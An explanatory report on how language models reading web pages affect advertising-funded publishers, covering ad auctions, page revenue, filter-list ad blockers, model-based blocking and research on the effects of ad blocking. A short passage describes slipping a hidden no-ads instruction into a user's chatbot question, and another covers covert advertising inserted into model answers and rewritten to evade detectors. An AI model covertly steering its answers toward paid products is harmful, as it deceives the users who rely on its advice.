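# Language models that read web pages for people, and what they do to advertising-funded websites

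## How advertising pays for free web pages

Advertising pays for much of what people read for free on the web. A publisher, meaning anyone who puts pages online, from a national newspaper to the owner of a hobby site, gives the text away and sells space around it to advertisers. This arrangement depends on people opening the pages. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now answer a question using other people's pages, or open a page and click through it for someone who never looks at it. Somebody still uses the text, but the advertisement next to it may reach nobody. How much the publisher loses depends on the step at which the advertiser pays.

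The *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which the accounting firm PwC prepares each year for the American online advertising trade body IAB, puts US internet advertising revenue at $294.6 billion for 2025, up 13.9% from the year before. Search advertising brought in $114.2 billion of this, and display advertising, the banners and similar formats that fill most free pages, brought in $81.6 billion. Search advertisers pay when someone clicks the link, while display advertisers usually pay each time the ad is shown. Small publishers sell little of this advertising themselves. The ten largest sellers took 84.1% of the revenue and everyone outside the top 25 shared 7.5%, about $22 billion, although large networks such as Google's pay part of their revenue to the sites that carry the ads.

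### What search engines give in return for copying

Search engines read the web long before language models did. A search engine uses a program called a crawler to fetch pages automatically, and stores copies in an index. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the stored pages and shows a list of links, each with a line or two of text. Clicking a link takes the reader to the publisher's site, and a visit that arrives through a link on another service is called a referral. The search engine usually doesn't pay the publisher for the copy, but the publisher tolerates the copying because referrals bring readers, who attract advertising.

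News publishers, at least, seem to have benefited from this exchange. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews earlier research on Google News, which lists headlines and links to the stories. Traffic to other publishers fell when Google News dropped articles from the Associated Press, and Spanish publishers lost visits while the service was unavailable in Spain. Google handles roughly 90% of the world's searches, so it sets the terms of the exchange for most sites.

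Google also earns money from advertisements on the websites it sends people to. Stratechery's *The Agentic Web and Original Sin*, an essay on how the web might support itself once software does the browsing, places the company at the centre of the advertising-funded web because it sent people to the right site and then sold and served the advertisements there.

### What happens when a page loads

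Most display advertising changes hands automatically, in an auction that starts when the reader opens the page and ends a fraction of a second later. In outline:

1. The reader's browser requests the page. The publisher's server returns the text, together with a short script for each advertising space.
2. The browser runs the scripts, which contact the publisher's ad server, the software that decides what goes into each space. If the publisher has not already sold the space directly, the ad server offers it for sale through a supply-side platform, a service that sells on publishers' behalf.
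3. An ad exchange passes the offer to demand-side platforms, which bid for advertisers. They set their bids by what they know of the page and of the person reading it.
4. The highest bidder wins, and the browser fetches that bidder's advertisement and begins to draw it.
5. A counter records one impression. The advertiser owes the price, each intermediary keeps a fee, and the publisher receives what remains.

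Many impressions involve more parties than this. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) lists ten kinds of participant that may take part in a single impression, including data brokers and firms that check whether the advertisement ran. Google fills several of these roles, running both a widely used ad server and the exchange AdX. The US government tried to make Google sell AdX, but a federal judge rejected that demand in September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

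An impression is one showing of one advertisement. Under the *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (IAB Tech Lab and Media Rating Council, 2017), an impression counts only if the advertisement has reached the reader's device and the browser has started to render it, that is, to add it to the page. The signal must come from the reader's browser, so a server may not record an impression just because it has sent out the page. A browser that loads a page in advance, in case the reader clicks on it, may not record one either. No part of the advertisement has to appear on the screen, and Gordon and colleagues cite an estimate that about 45% of rendered advertisements never do. Buyers who care about the difference use a stricter measure, the viewable impression.

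The guidelines also exclude impressions and clicks that did not come from an interested human, which the industry calls invalid traffic. Measurement firms must filter out known robots, but more elaborate detection, aimed at machines that pass for people, is only "strongly encouraged". A program that fetches only the text of a page produces no impression, because it never runs the scripts, but one that drives a complete browser can. The publisher may then be paid for that impression unless someone detects that the visitor was a machine.

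The intermediaries' share is large, and estimates of it vary. Gordon and colleagues report a 2017 finding by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents American advertisers, that 58 cents of each dollar spent through automated buying went on space and audience, and the other 42 went on fees and data costs. In the *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a quarterly survey of automated buying by Fiducia, an ANA technology partner, transaction costs were 27.2% of spending. The difference may not reflect a trend, because the newer figure covers advertisers who signed up to have their spending examined, and 41.6% of the spending it tracks went to connected television rather than web pages.

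### What a page view earns

Advertisers buy impressions by the thousand. The price of a thousand is the CPM, short for "cost per mille". A publisher's income from display advertising is then a plain product:

income = visits × pages per visit × advertisements per page × CPM ÷ 1,000

If a page carries four advertisements, each sold at a CPM of $5, a thousand views of the page make 4,000 impressions and earn the publisher 4,000 × $5 ÷ 1,000 = $20. This is the page revenue, or RPM ("revenue per mille"), which is the publisher's earnings from all the advertisements on a page per thousand page views. Publishers usually calculate it from their accounts. Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)*, a help page for sites that carry advertisements through AdSense, divides estimated earnings by page views and multiplies by 1,000, so 15 cents from 25 page views makes an RPM of $6.

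Five dollars is a reasonable round figure for the CPM. In the second quarter of 2025, ANA found an average of $4.41 in open auctions, where any advertiser can bid, and $7.15 in private auctions limited to invited bidders. A year later, Fiducia reported averages of $6.55 and $7.90 for two groups of advertisers, with television ads included.

These are the prices that advertisers pay, though, and the publisher earns the full $20 only if it keeps all of that money. If transaction costs take 27.2%, $3.64 of each $5 is left and the thousand page views earn $14.56. At the 2017 split, they earn $11.60. The formula also counts every space as sold, but some spaces sometimes go unsold.

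Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits a month and visitors open 1.5 pages per visit on average. At $20 per thousand page views, its 150,000 page views earn $3,000 a month, or two cents per page view and three cents per visit. Very few sites can survive on a small number of readers at that rate, so publishers care a great deal about traffic volume and about the search engine that sends them readers.

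Because the formula multiplies its factors, cutting any one of them by a tenth cuts the income by a tenth. Losing 10,000 visits costs this site $300 a month, and so does removing all four advertisements for a tenth of its readers. The two losses differ slightly in practice, because a reader who visits the site and sees no advertisements may still subscribe or come back next week.

### Why readers pay nothing

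Economists call an advertising-funded website a two-sided market because it serves both readers and advertisers, and the advertisers come to reach the readers. The site has to set prices for the two groups together, and it often earns more by charging readers little or nothing, because it sells advertisers access to them. Free newspapers and commercial radio work the same way.

The reader's price tends to fall to zero because even a small charge can drive away enough readers to reduce a publisher's income. Suppose the publisher in the example, which earns two cents per page view from advertising, starts charging one cent a page. Each reader who stays now brings in three cents instead of two, and each one who leaves takes two cents away, so the publisher earns less than before if more than a third of them leave. In general, with advertising income *a* per page view and a charge *p*, the charge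 reduces income once the share of readers who leave exceeds *p* ÷ (*a* + *p*). A publisher can easily lose a third of its readers, because another page on the same subject is usually one click away and free. Card companies' fees also make one-cent payments unworkable.

People have long argued about whether advertising was a good way to fund the web. In 2014 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman called advertising the web's "original sin" because it rewards companies for building profiles of their users. Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote one of the first popular browsers, has used the same phrase for the failure to build payment into the browser in the 1990s. He says his company tried, but the banks and card companies would not cooperate.

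Stratechery, which retells both stories, disagrees with both men. It argues that payment by the page would have failed whatever the banks did, because people dislike repeatedly deciding whether the next article is worth paying for, and advertising gave readers, publishers and advertisers each something they wanted. The essay concedes that much of what advertising has paid for is bad. All three would presumably agree that advertisers pay for human attention, so the model works only while humans visit the pages.

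### Four ways a language model comes between reader and page

The chain, then, runs from the referral to the page view, from the page view to the impression, and from the impression to a person who might buy something. A language model can break it in four places:

- It can strip the advertisements out of a page that the person still opens and reads, which breaks the link between page view and impression.
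- It can answer the question itself, as Google's AI Overviews do above the ordinary search results, so that the person never opens the page and the chain breaks at the referral.
- Built into the browser, it can summarise a page that is already open, which breaks the link between opening a page and reading down it, past the remaining advertisements and on to the next page.
- Working as an agent, a model that clicks and fills in forms to carry out a task, it can visit the page with no human watching, which breaks the link between the impression and the person whom the advertiser wanted to reach.

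Stripping the advertisements from a page sets the formula's number of advertisements per page to zero for that reader. When a reader gets an answer instead of visiting the page, the publisher loses the visit and everything multiplied by it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan are among those who have measured the loss of clicks. Google disputes that its overviews work against publishers. The overviews link to some of their sources, and the company argues that easier searching can lead people to useful pages.

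When a language model in the browser summarizes a page, the publisher loses less advertising revenue than it might seem. The page has already loaded, so the advertisements near the top have probably been counted as impressions, which are valid even if nobody sees the advertisements. The publisher may still lose revenue from advertisements that load only as the reader scrolls, and from a second page the reader might otherwise have opened.

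An agent is the strangest of the four, since every factor in the formula can look normal. The agent visits the page, its browser displays four advertisements, and a counter may log them. But advertisers who come to suspect that machines are viewing their ads have reason to pay a lower CPM for all visitors, including people.

### Three kinds of crawler

A language model needs a copy of a page to answer from it, and site owners now see crawlers that collect pages for different purposes. Some companies give each kind of crawler its own name. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses OAI-SearchBot to build the index for its search feature, GPTBot to gather text for training models, and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages when a user's request calls for them.

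Indexing crawlers, the older kind, return to a page regularly to keep their copy up to date. The visits themselves earn the publisher nothing, but they can lead to many referrals. Training crawlers collect text from which a model learns general patterns of language and fact. The model can seldom direct readers to a particular page, so the publisher can expect no referrals, and it earns nothing from the copy unless it has negotiated a payment.

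A crawler that fetches a page to answer a live question does so for a person who might otherwise have reached the page through a search result. The answer may link to the page, and the person may follow the link. If the person doesn't visit, the publisher has served the page without showing any advertisements. Of the three kinds of fetch, this one most directly takes the place of a lost reader, and it recurs with every question.

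Google's AI Overviews draw on the same index as its ordinary search results. When a publisher lets Google copy a page in order to get referrals, Google can also use that copy to write an answer that may leave readers with no need to visit the site.

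## How ad blockers work, and what a language model adds

An ad blocker removes advertisements from web pages. It is usually a browser extension, a small program that a person adds to the browser. Nearly all ad blockers rely on filter lists, which are text files containing thousands of rules. Each rule describes either a web address that delivers advertising or a part of a page that displays it. The blocker compares what the browser is loading with these rules and blocks or hides anything that matches, so it doesn't need to interpret the page.

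Most ad blockers start from EasyList, which dates from 2005. According to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck's *Agentic AI* (2026), a small group of volunteers maintains it in public. Anyone can suggest a change or, if they dislike a decision, copy the list and run a different version.

### What the rules do while a page loads

The most efficient way to remove an advertisement is not to fetch it. A network rule such as `||ads.example^` stops the browser from contacting ads.example or any of its subdomains. If a rule blocks the advertising script or its call to the ad server, the auction for that ad space never starts and the publisher earns nothing from it.

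Some advertisements come from the same server as the article, and blocking that server would break the site. For these, the lists contain cosmetic rules, which hide parts of the page. The rule `news.example##.ad-banner` hides every element on news.example that the site's designers labelled "ad-banner". Cosmetic rules also hide the empty boxes that network rules leave behind. Cosmetic rules make up more than 40% of EasyList, according to Google's *Content filtering*, a guide for Chrome extension developers.

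Publishers can detect an ad blocker by placing a fake advertisement on the page and checking whether it disappears, or by checking whether a piece of advertising software has failed to load. They can then ask the reader to switch the blocker off. List maintainers respond with scriptlets, small pieces of JavaScript that the blocker runs inside the page. A scriptlet might disable the check by halting any script that tries to read a particular browser setting.

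### Where the lists fail

This works very well on most pages. Ad-Shield, a company that helps publishers earn money from visitors who block ads, describes the results as nearly flawless for everyday users, because most web advertising still comes from separate advertising domains. The company has a commercial reason to make blockers sound effective, but the tests below also suggest that they work well.

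Ad blockers fail mostly on advertising that a site serves itself. A sponsored article sits on the publisher's own server, in the same layout as the journalism, and often only its wording shows that it is an advertisement. Cosmetic rules can hide it if the site labels sponsored pieces consistently, but if a redesign renames the page elements, the rules stop working until somebody writes new ones. Some sites defeat such rules permanently. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025), an account of experiments at the ad-blocking company AdGuard, shows a Facebook post in which randomised code hides the word "Sponsored" from any rule that searches for it.

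Trackers, the scripts that record what people do online, can evade filter lists by operating through the visited site's own domain. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026) assembled roughly 8,700 requests from trackers that do this. EasyList and its companion for trackers, EasyPrivacy, flagged none of them. The researchers then generated 181 new rules, which caught 63% of the requests and wrongly matched 3% of a set of harmless ones. So lists can catch up, but someone has to update them for each new technique.

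Few people maintain the filter lists that ad blockers use. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, reports that browsers never trigger about 90% of the rules in one such list, EasyList, and that many of these rules are out of date. Gamba and colleagues report that a mistaken rule can stay in place for weeks or months.

### What Chrome's Manifest V3 changed

Every Chrome extension includes a manifest, a file that declares what the extension may do. Google has changed what a manifest can permit. Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker could inspect each request as the browser made it and run its own code to decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome checks requests against them. Google says it made the change for speed and security, since malicious extensions had used the old powers to steal data and insert advertisements.

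Chrome disabled the older extensions for all users in July 2025, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Google removed the last of them, including uBlock Origin, from its store on August 31, 2026. Two years earlier, uBlock Origin had more than 34 million Chrome users.

Much of the criticism concerned limits on the number of rules, which now look fairly generous. Google guarantees each extension 30,000 built-in rules and allows up to 330,000 if no other extension is using the shared allowance, while EasyList has about 35,000 network rules. Google's documentation also says a blocker can add 30,000 simple rules at any time, which contradicts the claim in The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* that blockers can't adapt without sending an update through the store's review. The cap is 5,000 for riskier rules, such as those that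 redirect requests, because an extension could use them to insert affiliate links, as Google's *Improvements to content filtering in Manifest V3* explains. The more serious loss is that blockers can no longer run their own code on a request before deciding what to do with it.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), an experiment at Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites, with ten rounds of visits. The average difference was 0.04 advertisements per site, which could be due to chance. However, the new versions left more empty boxes on the page. In 100 side-by-side comparisons, 14 showed boxes only with the new version and two only with the old.

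The researchers visited only home pages and dropped sites that try to stop ad blockers, where custom code would help most. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the new blockers handle ordinary pages, but weak evidence about difficult ones. Gamba and colleagues describe the reduction in capability as substantial but acknowledge that extension developers disagree about its practical effect. People who want the older extensions can still use Firefox, Brave or, for now, Opera.

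Manifest V3 still lets extensions read and alter a page after it has loaded, which is when a language model would be used.

### Asking a model what is advertising

A model-based blocker sends part of a page (its text, its code or a screenshot) to a language model with a question such as "Is this an advertisement?" If the answer is yes, the blocker hides that element. The model can also rewrite the whole page without the advertising. In principle, this catches ads that filter lists miss, because a sponsored article still reads like a sales pitch after the site is redesigned.

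Developers had tried machine learning before. In 2019 Brave, which makes a browser with a built-in blocker, presented AdGraph, a system that traced how the scripts and requests on a page connect and classified them with 95–98% accuracy. A later Brave system, PERCIVAL, recognised advertising images 97% of the time. Neither replaced the lists. Topciu says this is because volunteers maintain very good lists for free, while a specialised model needs expensive training data and can be vulnerable to images or code designed to fool it. A general language model needs no such training data, because the developer describes in words what to look for. Topciu built a first prototype in a few hours.

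That prototype filtered out political posts rather than advertisements. It blurred every post on the social network X, asked a model whether each was about politics, and unblurred those that weren't. A second version sent screenshots instead of text so it could judge posts that were mostly pictures. Both worked, but Topciu concluded that a model couldn't replace filter lists. A page has thousands of elements, and checking them all would be slow and expensive, so another method would still have to choose which ones the model checks.

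Topciu therefore put the model inside the filter rules. An ordinary rule selects some elements, and a new condition hides only those whose meaning fits a description. The prototype offers three ways to check:

| Method | How it decides | Accuracy in Topciu's tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Converts text to numbers and measures how close it is in meaning to the description | A small model on the user's computer made no errors; OpenAI's cloud model did poorly | Very short |
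| Prompt | Asks a language model whether the text fits | Some cloud models made no errors; models on the user's computer did worse | Under one second to over four |
| Vision | Asks a model about a screenshot | Very high, even for models on the user's computer | 10 to 15 seconds |

These are a developer's own tests of a prototype, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would do on the whole web. The delays were measured in October 2025 and newer models have probably shortened them, but a reader who has already waited for the page will notice even a one-second delay.

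As a rough estimate of the cost, suppose that a page's text and code come to 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that a cheap cloud model charges 10 cents per million tokens. Checking the page then costs 0.2 cents, a tenth of the two cents that the example publisher earns from it. Someone who opens 100 pages a day would pay $6 a month, or 60 cents if a filter rule first narrowed each page to ten elements of 200 tokens each. One person could afford either amount, but the total would be large for a company that gives a blocker away to tens of millions of people.

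Model-based blocking may also do less harm to publishers than ordinary blocking. A network rule acts before the ad auction, but a model that analyzes a screenshot can act only after the advertisement has appeared on the page. By then the impression has probably been counted, so the advertiser pays even if the reader sees only a blur or nothing.

### How well a model's judgement matches a person's

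Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) tested a related skill, recognizing problematic ads, more carefully in *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*. They wanted to know whether people who use Adblock Plus see worse ads, since by default it lets through ads that meet its "Acceptable Ads" standard. Trained annotators labeled 1,200 ads as problematic or not, with four people judging each ad. Problematic ads included those with deceptive claims, fake buttons, content unsuitable for children and similar faults. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

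Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.89, and the model agreed with them at 0.79. The model's score depended heavily on its instructions, and without a list of keywords for each category it was only 0.44. The larger GPT-4o, given the keywords, did no better than the small model.

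When the model called an advertisement problematic, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 84% of the problematic ones. Many of its mistakes were overreactions, such as treating open bars as alcohol promotion and flagging an ordinary American Express savings rate as deceptive.

This result is encouraging for a blocker meant to hide only bad advertisements. However, the researchers had already located the advertisements with code based on EasyList, so the study did not test finding them on a page.

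### When the advertisement is part of the answer

Chatbots now carry advertising too, and so far existing ad-blocking methods can remove it. ChatGPT usually shows its advertisements in separate, labelled boxes after the answer. On the Adblock Plus blog, Cornelius (2026) reports in *Ads are coming to AI. So far we've blocked 16 million* that filter rules from Adblock Plus and its sister product AdBlock removed 16 million advertisements from ChatGPT between late April and July 9. The figure is the company's own count. According to Ad-Shield's *Can Adblockers Block Ads in ChatGPT and Other LLM Chat Apps?* (2026), browser extensions can't reach the ChatGPT phone app, and blocking by address doesn't help because the advertisements seem to come from ChatGPT's own servers.

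An advertisement that the model had written into its answer would be much harder to remove. Suppose someone asks how to reseal a shower, and the answer is to scrape out the old sealant, dry the joint and apply a particular brand. If a sealant company paid for that mention, deleting the sentence also deletes a step. Replacing the brand with "a silicone sealant" keeps the step, but the blocker would have to determine that any silicone sealant will do. If nobody paid for the mention, the blocker would be removing honest advice.

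Researchers are working on how to write answers that contain advertisements. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to answer in exactly three sentences, name the advertiser once and connect the advertisement "very naturally" to the answer. Cutting the advertisement would remove one of the reply's three sentences.

AdGuard's *Fighting fire with fire*, written in 2023, before ChatGPT had advertisements, considers three ways to keep advertising out of a chatbot's answers. A blocker could ask a second model to rewrite the finished answer without promotion. This works however the advertisement got there, but every question needs a second model call. The blocker could instead add a hidden instruction to the user's question asking for no advertising. This adds almost no computation, but fails if the service guards against such instructions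 or inserts the advertisement afterwards. The user could also give that instruction at the start of the conversation and repeat it when the model stops following it. AdGuard preferred the first approach. Ad-Shield thinks doubling the computation for every answer would be too expensive at scale.

Disclosure law may make much of this unnecessary. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) assumes that US law requires chatbot companies to label the advertisements they insert, and an ordinary filter rule can match a consistent label. As of March 2026, Ad-Shield knew of no chatbot confirmed to be placing unlabelled paid recommendations in its answers.

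### Detecting hidden advertisements

If a company hid advertisements in a chatbot's answers, a blocker would have to recognise them from the text alone. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, 2024) first showed that this was possible, using advertisements that GPT-4 had inserted into real answers from search chatbots. Answers without inserted advertisements sometimes sounded like advertising too, especially where the chatbot had reused text from a brand's website.

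Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested what happens when advertisers try to avoid detection. They trained seven detectors on 44,727 chatbot answers, about a third of which contained advertisements that language models had inserted. They then had models rewrite the test advertisements in new styles, which were openly or covertly promotional and appealed to either emotion or reason.

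The best detector, a version of the language model ModernBERT that labels each word fragment separately, found 99.8% of the original advertisements and at least 98.8% of the rewritten ones. Simpler detectors that would run easily on a phone did much worse. One of them, a random forest, fell from 91% to 43% on covert advertisements written by newer models.

Those figures are less reassuring if advertisements are rare. In the original test, ModernBERT wrongly flagged about 10 of 4,316 clean answers, and the random forest flagged about 230. At those error rates, if one answer in a hundred contained a hidden advertisement, nearly a fifth of ModernBERT's alarms would be false, and more than four-fifths of the random forest's.

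A blocker must also find exactly which words to remove, and even ModernBERT was considerably weaker at this. It scored 0.80 on the original advertisements and 0.69 on the hardest ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed passages and false alarms lower the score.

Advertisers could respond by switching to covert advertisements, which were harder for nearly every detector to catch and which, according to some marketing studies, people receive more favourably anyway. They could also use newer models to write the advertisements, or stop inserting advertisements into finished answers. Heineking and colleagues describe proposals in which advertisers bid to influence the choice of each word as the model writes, so that commercial influence may run through the entire answer. Their experiments did not cover this case, because every advertisement in their data was inserted into an existing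 answer. A blocker could not restore the original version of an answer written under that influence, because no ad-free version would exist.

### How much of this people use

In late 2026, model-based blocking is still at the prototype stage. Topciu released the AdGuard research as an extension called AI AdBlocker. According to the Chrome Web Store's *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)*, it needs configuration and may need tuning for individual sites. Chromeboard's *Llm Ad Blocker* (2026) lists an extension from Fastino, with 49 users, that uses a small model on the user's own computer to look for advertisements in chatbot answers. Adblock Plus had tens of millions of users on Chrome alone in 2024, and its ordinary rules still catch the existing chatbot advertisements.

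Privacy is another obstacle, because a model-based blocker has to read everything on the page, and one that uses a cloud model sends the contents to another company. People already have reason to be careful with such tools. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes an extension that posed as a ChatGPT ad blocker and copied users' conversations to a channel on the chat service Discord.

A capable model inside the browser would solve the privacy problem and remove most of the cost. Chrome already includes a small model that extensions can use, and Topciu considers this the most promising route to a working product. Ad blockers would then depend on a model supplied by Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

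## What ad blocking did to publishers before language models

People were reading web pages without advertisements long before language models could remove them. Few people used ad blockers in 2012 and many did by 2016, so there is about a decade of evidence on what happens to a site when a large share of its readers see the text without the advertising.

### How many people block

The newest count comes from eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus. According to its *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026), 1.1 billion people, about 30% of all internet users, blocked advertisements in the last quarter of 2025. About 629 million blocked them on phones and 448 million on desktop computers. Since 2023, desktop blocking has shrunk by 4% and phone blocking has grown by 27%. The growth on phones was mainly in poorer countries, where people want to save data. The share of internet users who block advertisements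 is 33% in the United States, 31% in Germany and 15% in Japan.

eyeo has reason to count generously, because it makes money from showing selected advertisements to these people. It counts anyone who has chosen a product that offers ad blocking, including some browsers and private-network apps, so the total may include people who block very little. Older figures show how much the method matters. Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2017), in *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?*, report two estimates for the United States in about 2015. One, based on downloads of filter lists, implied that up to 16% of internet users blocked. The other, from a panel of people whose browsing a research firm monitored, gave 9%.

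### What a blocked advertisement costs

Huddleston (2015) reported an estimate by Adobe and PageFair, a start-up that helped sites deal with blockers, that publishers would lose nearly $22 billion to ad blocking that year. eyeo (2023) forecast a loss of $54 billion for 2024, about 8% of the world's advertising spending. eyeo, which sells tools for recovering lost advertising revenue, added that the loss could have reached $116 billion without such tools.

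Such totals depend on what the blocked readers would otherwise have earned for the sites, and nobody can observe that. Some of them would have stayed away if they had to look at advertisements. Sites that sell part of their space directly to advertisers also lose less at first. Shiller and colleagues cite an industry source who put the price of a directly sold impression at five times that of one sold automatically. A direct contract promises a fixed number of impressions, so the site can fulfil its contracts first and let blocking eat into the cheap remainder. If a site has *T* impressions and sells *D* of them directly at price *p*, then

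income = *p* × *D* + (*p* ÷ 5) × (*T* − *D*) = (*p* ÷ 5) × (4*D* + *T*)

A site that sells half its ad impressions directly loses only 3.3% of its income when readers block 10% of its impressions. Once readers block more than half, each additional blocked impression costs the site five times as much. Small sites rarely have staff to sell ads directly, so they lose 10% of their income when readers block 10% of their impressions.

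### More visits at first, fewer later

In Shiller and colleagues' model, people visit a site if they think it is worth the annoyance of its advertising. The site gets *q*₀ visits with advertisements and would get a larger number, *q*₁, without them. If a share *α* of people install a blocker, visits rise to *q*₀ + *α*(*q*₁ − *q*₀), and income falls to (1 − *α*) of what it was. The example site from the first section has 100,000 visits and $3,000 a month. If it would get 120,000 visits without advertising and a fifth of people block, visits rise to 104,000 and income falls to $2,400. The site then has less to spend on its pages, and visits may later fall below their original level.

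The best evidence on the early stage comes from a European newspaper whose site was free and did not turn blocker users away. Yan, Miller and Skiera (2020), in *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?*, analysed 79,856 of its registered readers over 16 weeks in 2015. They matched people who started using a blocker with people who didn't, by age, income, browser and earlier reading habits, and compared how each group's reading changed. The new blocker users read 43.3% more articles in the first two weeks or so, and 21.5% more after that. This was mostly because they went straight to the site more often, as they read only slightly more per visit. They also read more political and economic news.

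The early figure may be too high. The researchers could detect a blocker only when its user visited, so everyone they counted as a new blocker user had visited that week. This problem affects the later figure less. People who gave up their blockers read about a quarter less, although that result could be due to chance. Any extra reading earned the newspaper nothing from advertising, and would be worth something only if some of those readers went on to pay.

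Shiller and colleagues studied ad blocking over years instead of weeks. They took the share of visitors who blocked ads at 2,574 sites from PageFair's software, and the sites' traffic ranks between 2013 and 2016 from Alexa, a company that ranked websites by popularity. For each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked ads, a site's rank worsened by about 0.6% over 35 months, and a 1% worsening in rank corresponded to a drop in traffic of about 1%. The effect was strongest at less popular sites, as expected from the arithmetic of direct sales.

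Sites that were already declining might have attracted more visitors with ad blockers. To check, the researchers looked at 2013, before ad blocking was common enough to do much harm, and found that the sites with more blocking were not yet declining. They also used differences in ad blocker use between countries, which should have little to do with any one site's quality, and got consistent results. They later found that the affected sites published less over time, which supports the idea that lost income reduced what the sites could offer.

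The paper's findings warrant some caution. Ryan worked for PageFair, which reviewed the paper but did not control its conclusions. The sites had all chosen to install PageFair's software, perhaps because they were already worried about ad blocking. The median site ranked only about 210,000th in the world. PageFair typically measured blocking at a site for a few months, so the researchers had to assume that blocking there had started from almost nothing.

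If the estimate is right, the example site ends up with 12% fewer visits when a fifth of its visitors block advertisements. It has 88,000 visits, advertisements appear on 70,400 of them, and the site earns $2,112 a month. Of the $888 it has lost, $600 comes from the blocked advertisements and $288 from people who no longer visit.

### Would the blockers have bought anything?

One defence of ad blocking is that the people it removes from the audience would mostly have ignored the advertisements. eyeo cites research in which sites forced banners on ad-blocker users, who then spent 10–20% less time on the page and gave the banners less attention. Advertisers would lose little by not reaching such people and might pay more for the attentive readers who remain. But if a fifth of impressions disappear, the price per thousand impressions (CPM) must rise by a quarter to keep publishers' income level.

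The defence probably goes too far. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Todri, who used data on individual consumers and found that ad blocking reduces online purchases. This means some people who block ads would have bought something after seeing one.

Blocking may also discipline sites that advertise too aggressively. In 2015, *The New York Times* measured the mobile home pages of 50 news sites and found that more than half the data was advertising and other material that blockers remove. The trade body IAB called ad blocking "robbery", but also a "crucial wakeup call" for an industry that had abused people's goodwill.

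Ad blocking can also encourage a site to show more advertisements, because the people who most dislike them tend to block first, leaving a more tolerant audience. The economists Anderson and Gans modelled this in 2011 and found that it could become a spiral, with heavier advertising making the site less and less appealing. Terry Taouss, who heads the committee for eyeo's Acceptable Ads programme, makes a similar complaint about the pressure on people who don't block. It is unclear whether this or the opposite effect has been stronger in practice.

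### Walls

Many publishers have responded with a wall, a message that covers the page until the reader allows advertisements on the site. In *To be Tough or Soft*, Zhao, Kalra and colleagues (2020) tested one in 2018 on the website of Forbes, Kalra's employer. For the first month, all 40,000 ad-blocker users in the study saw "acceptable" advertisements, the plainer kind that blocking companies agree to let through. Then a randomly chosen half saw the wall, while the other half continued as before.

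The wall cut page views per visit by 19.3% and time on the site by 23.0%, counting people who left immediately as having viewed nothing. Most of the decline came from casual readers. Page views fell by about 23% among the 86% of people who had used the site least. The wall had no measurable effect on the 1.4% who had used the site most, but that group was only about 540 people, too few to detect a modest effect.

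The share of visits that ended with the reader allowing advertisements rose from 48.3% in the first 20 days to 65.5% in the following 20. At least part of this rise came from people who refused and stopped coming, rather than from persuasion. Average visits per person fell from 1.96 to 1.33 between the same two periods.

Zhao and colleagues advise publishers against walls unless they have many loyal readers, but the study didn't measure income, which the advice depends on. With 19.3% fewer page views, a wall breaks even if each remaining page earns 24% more than a page with acceptable advertisements, or somewhat more after accounting for less frequent visits. That seems achievable for some sites, because readers who switch off the blocker see all of the site's advertisements.

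### Paying to be let through

eyeo started its Acceptable Ads programme in 2011. The programme's rules cover an advertisement's size, placement and behaviour. Small sites take part free and large companies pay, Google among them, according to AdExchanger. More than 400 million people now use blockers that take part, eyeo reports, and over nine in ten of them leave the default setting on.

The programme brings publishers some money from readers who would otherwise earn them nothing. The obvious objection is that eyeo profits from a problem it helps to create, since it removes advertisements and then charges large companies to show them. The filter also does not guarantee better advertisements. The researchers who tested GPT-4o-mini's judgement of advertisements were studying this programme, and they found that people with Acceptable Ads switched on saw 13.6% more problematic advertisements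 than people with no blocker, according to NYU Tandon's *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds*.

YouTube has been stricter. In 2023 it began asking blocker users worldwide to allow advertisements or pay for its ad-free subscription, and it stopped playing videos for some who did neither. The next year it extended the campaign to outside apps that play its videos without advertising. Some people have moved to browsers with blocking built in, such as Brave, which passed 100 million monthly users in October 2025. According to EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking*, platforms find this kind of blocking harder to detect than an extension. YouTube can risk annoying people because much of what it shows is hard to find elsewhere, but a site with a recipe or a football report usually can't.

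### Axel Springer v. Eyeo

Axel Springer, the German publisher of the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, shut out ad-blocker users from *Bild*'s website. Shiller and colleagues observed that the site's traffic rank worsened substantially afterwards. Springer also sued eyeo, first in 2015 under competition law. In 2016 a Cologne court accepted ad blocking but objected to charging companies for exceptions (Meyer 2016, *Major Ad-Blocker Suffers Defeat Over Business Model*). In April 2018 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that objection and found both practices lawful, according to CMS (2018), the law firm that acted for eyeo. A 2019 ruling in another case left open whether an ad blocker could break German cartel law, which restricts powerful companies (Henrich 2020, *Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law*).

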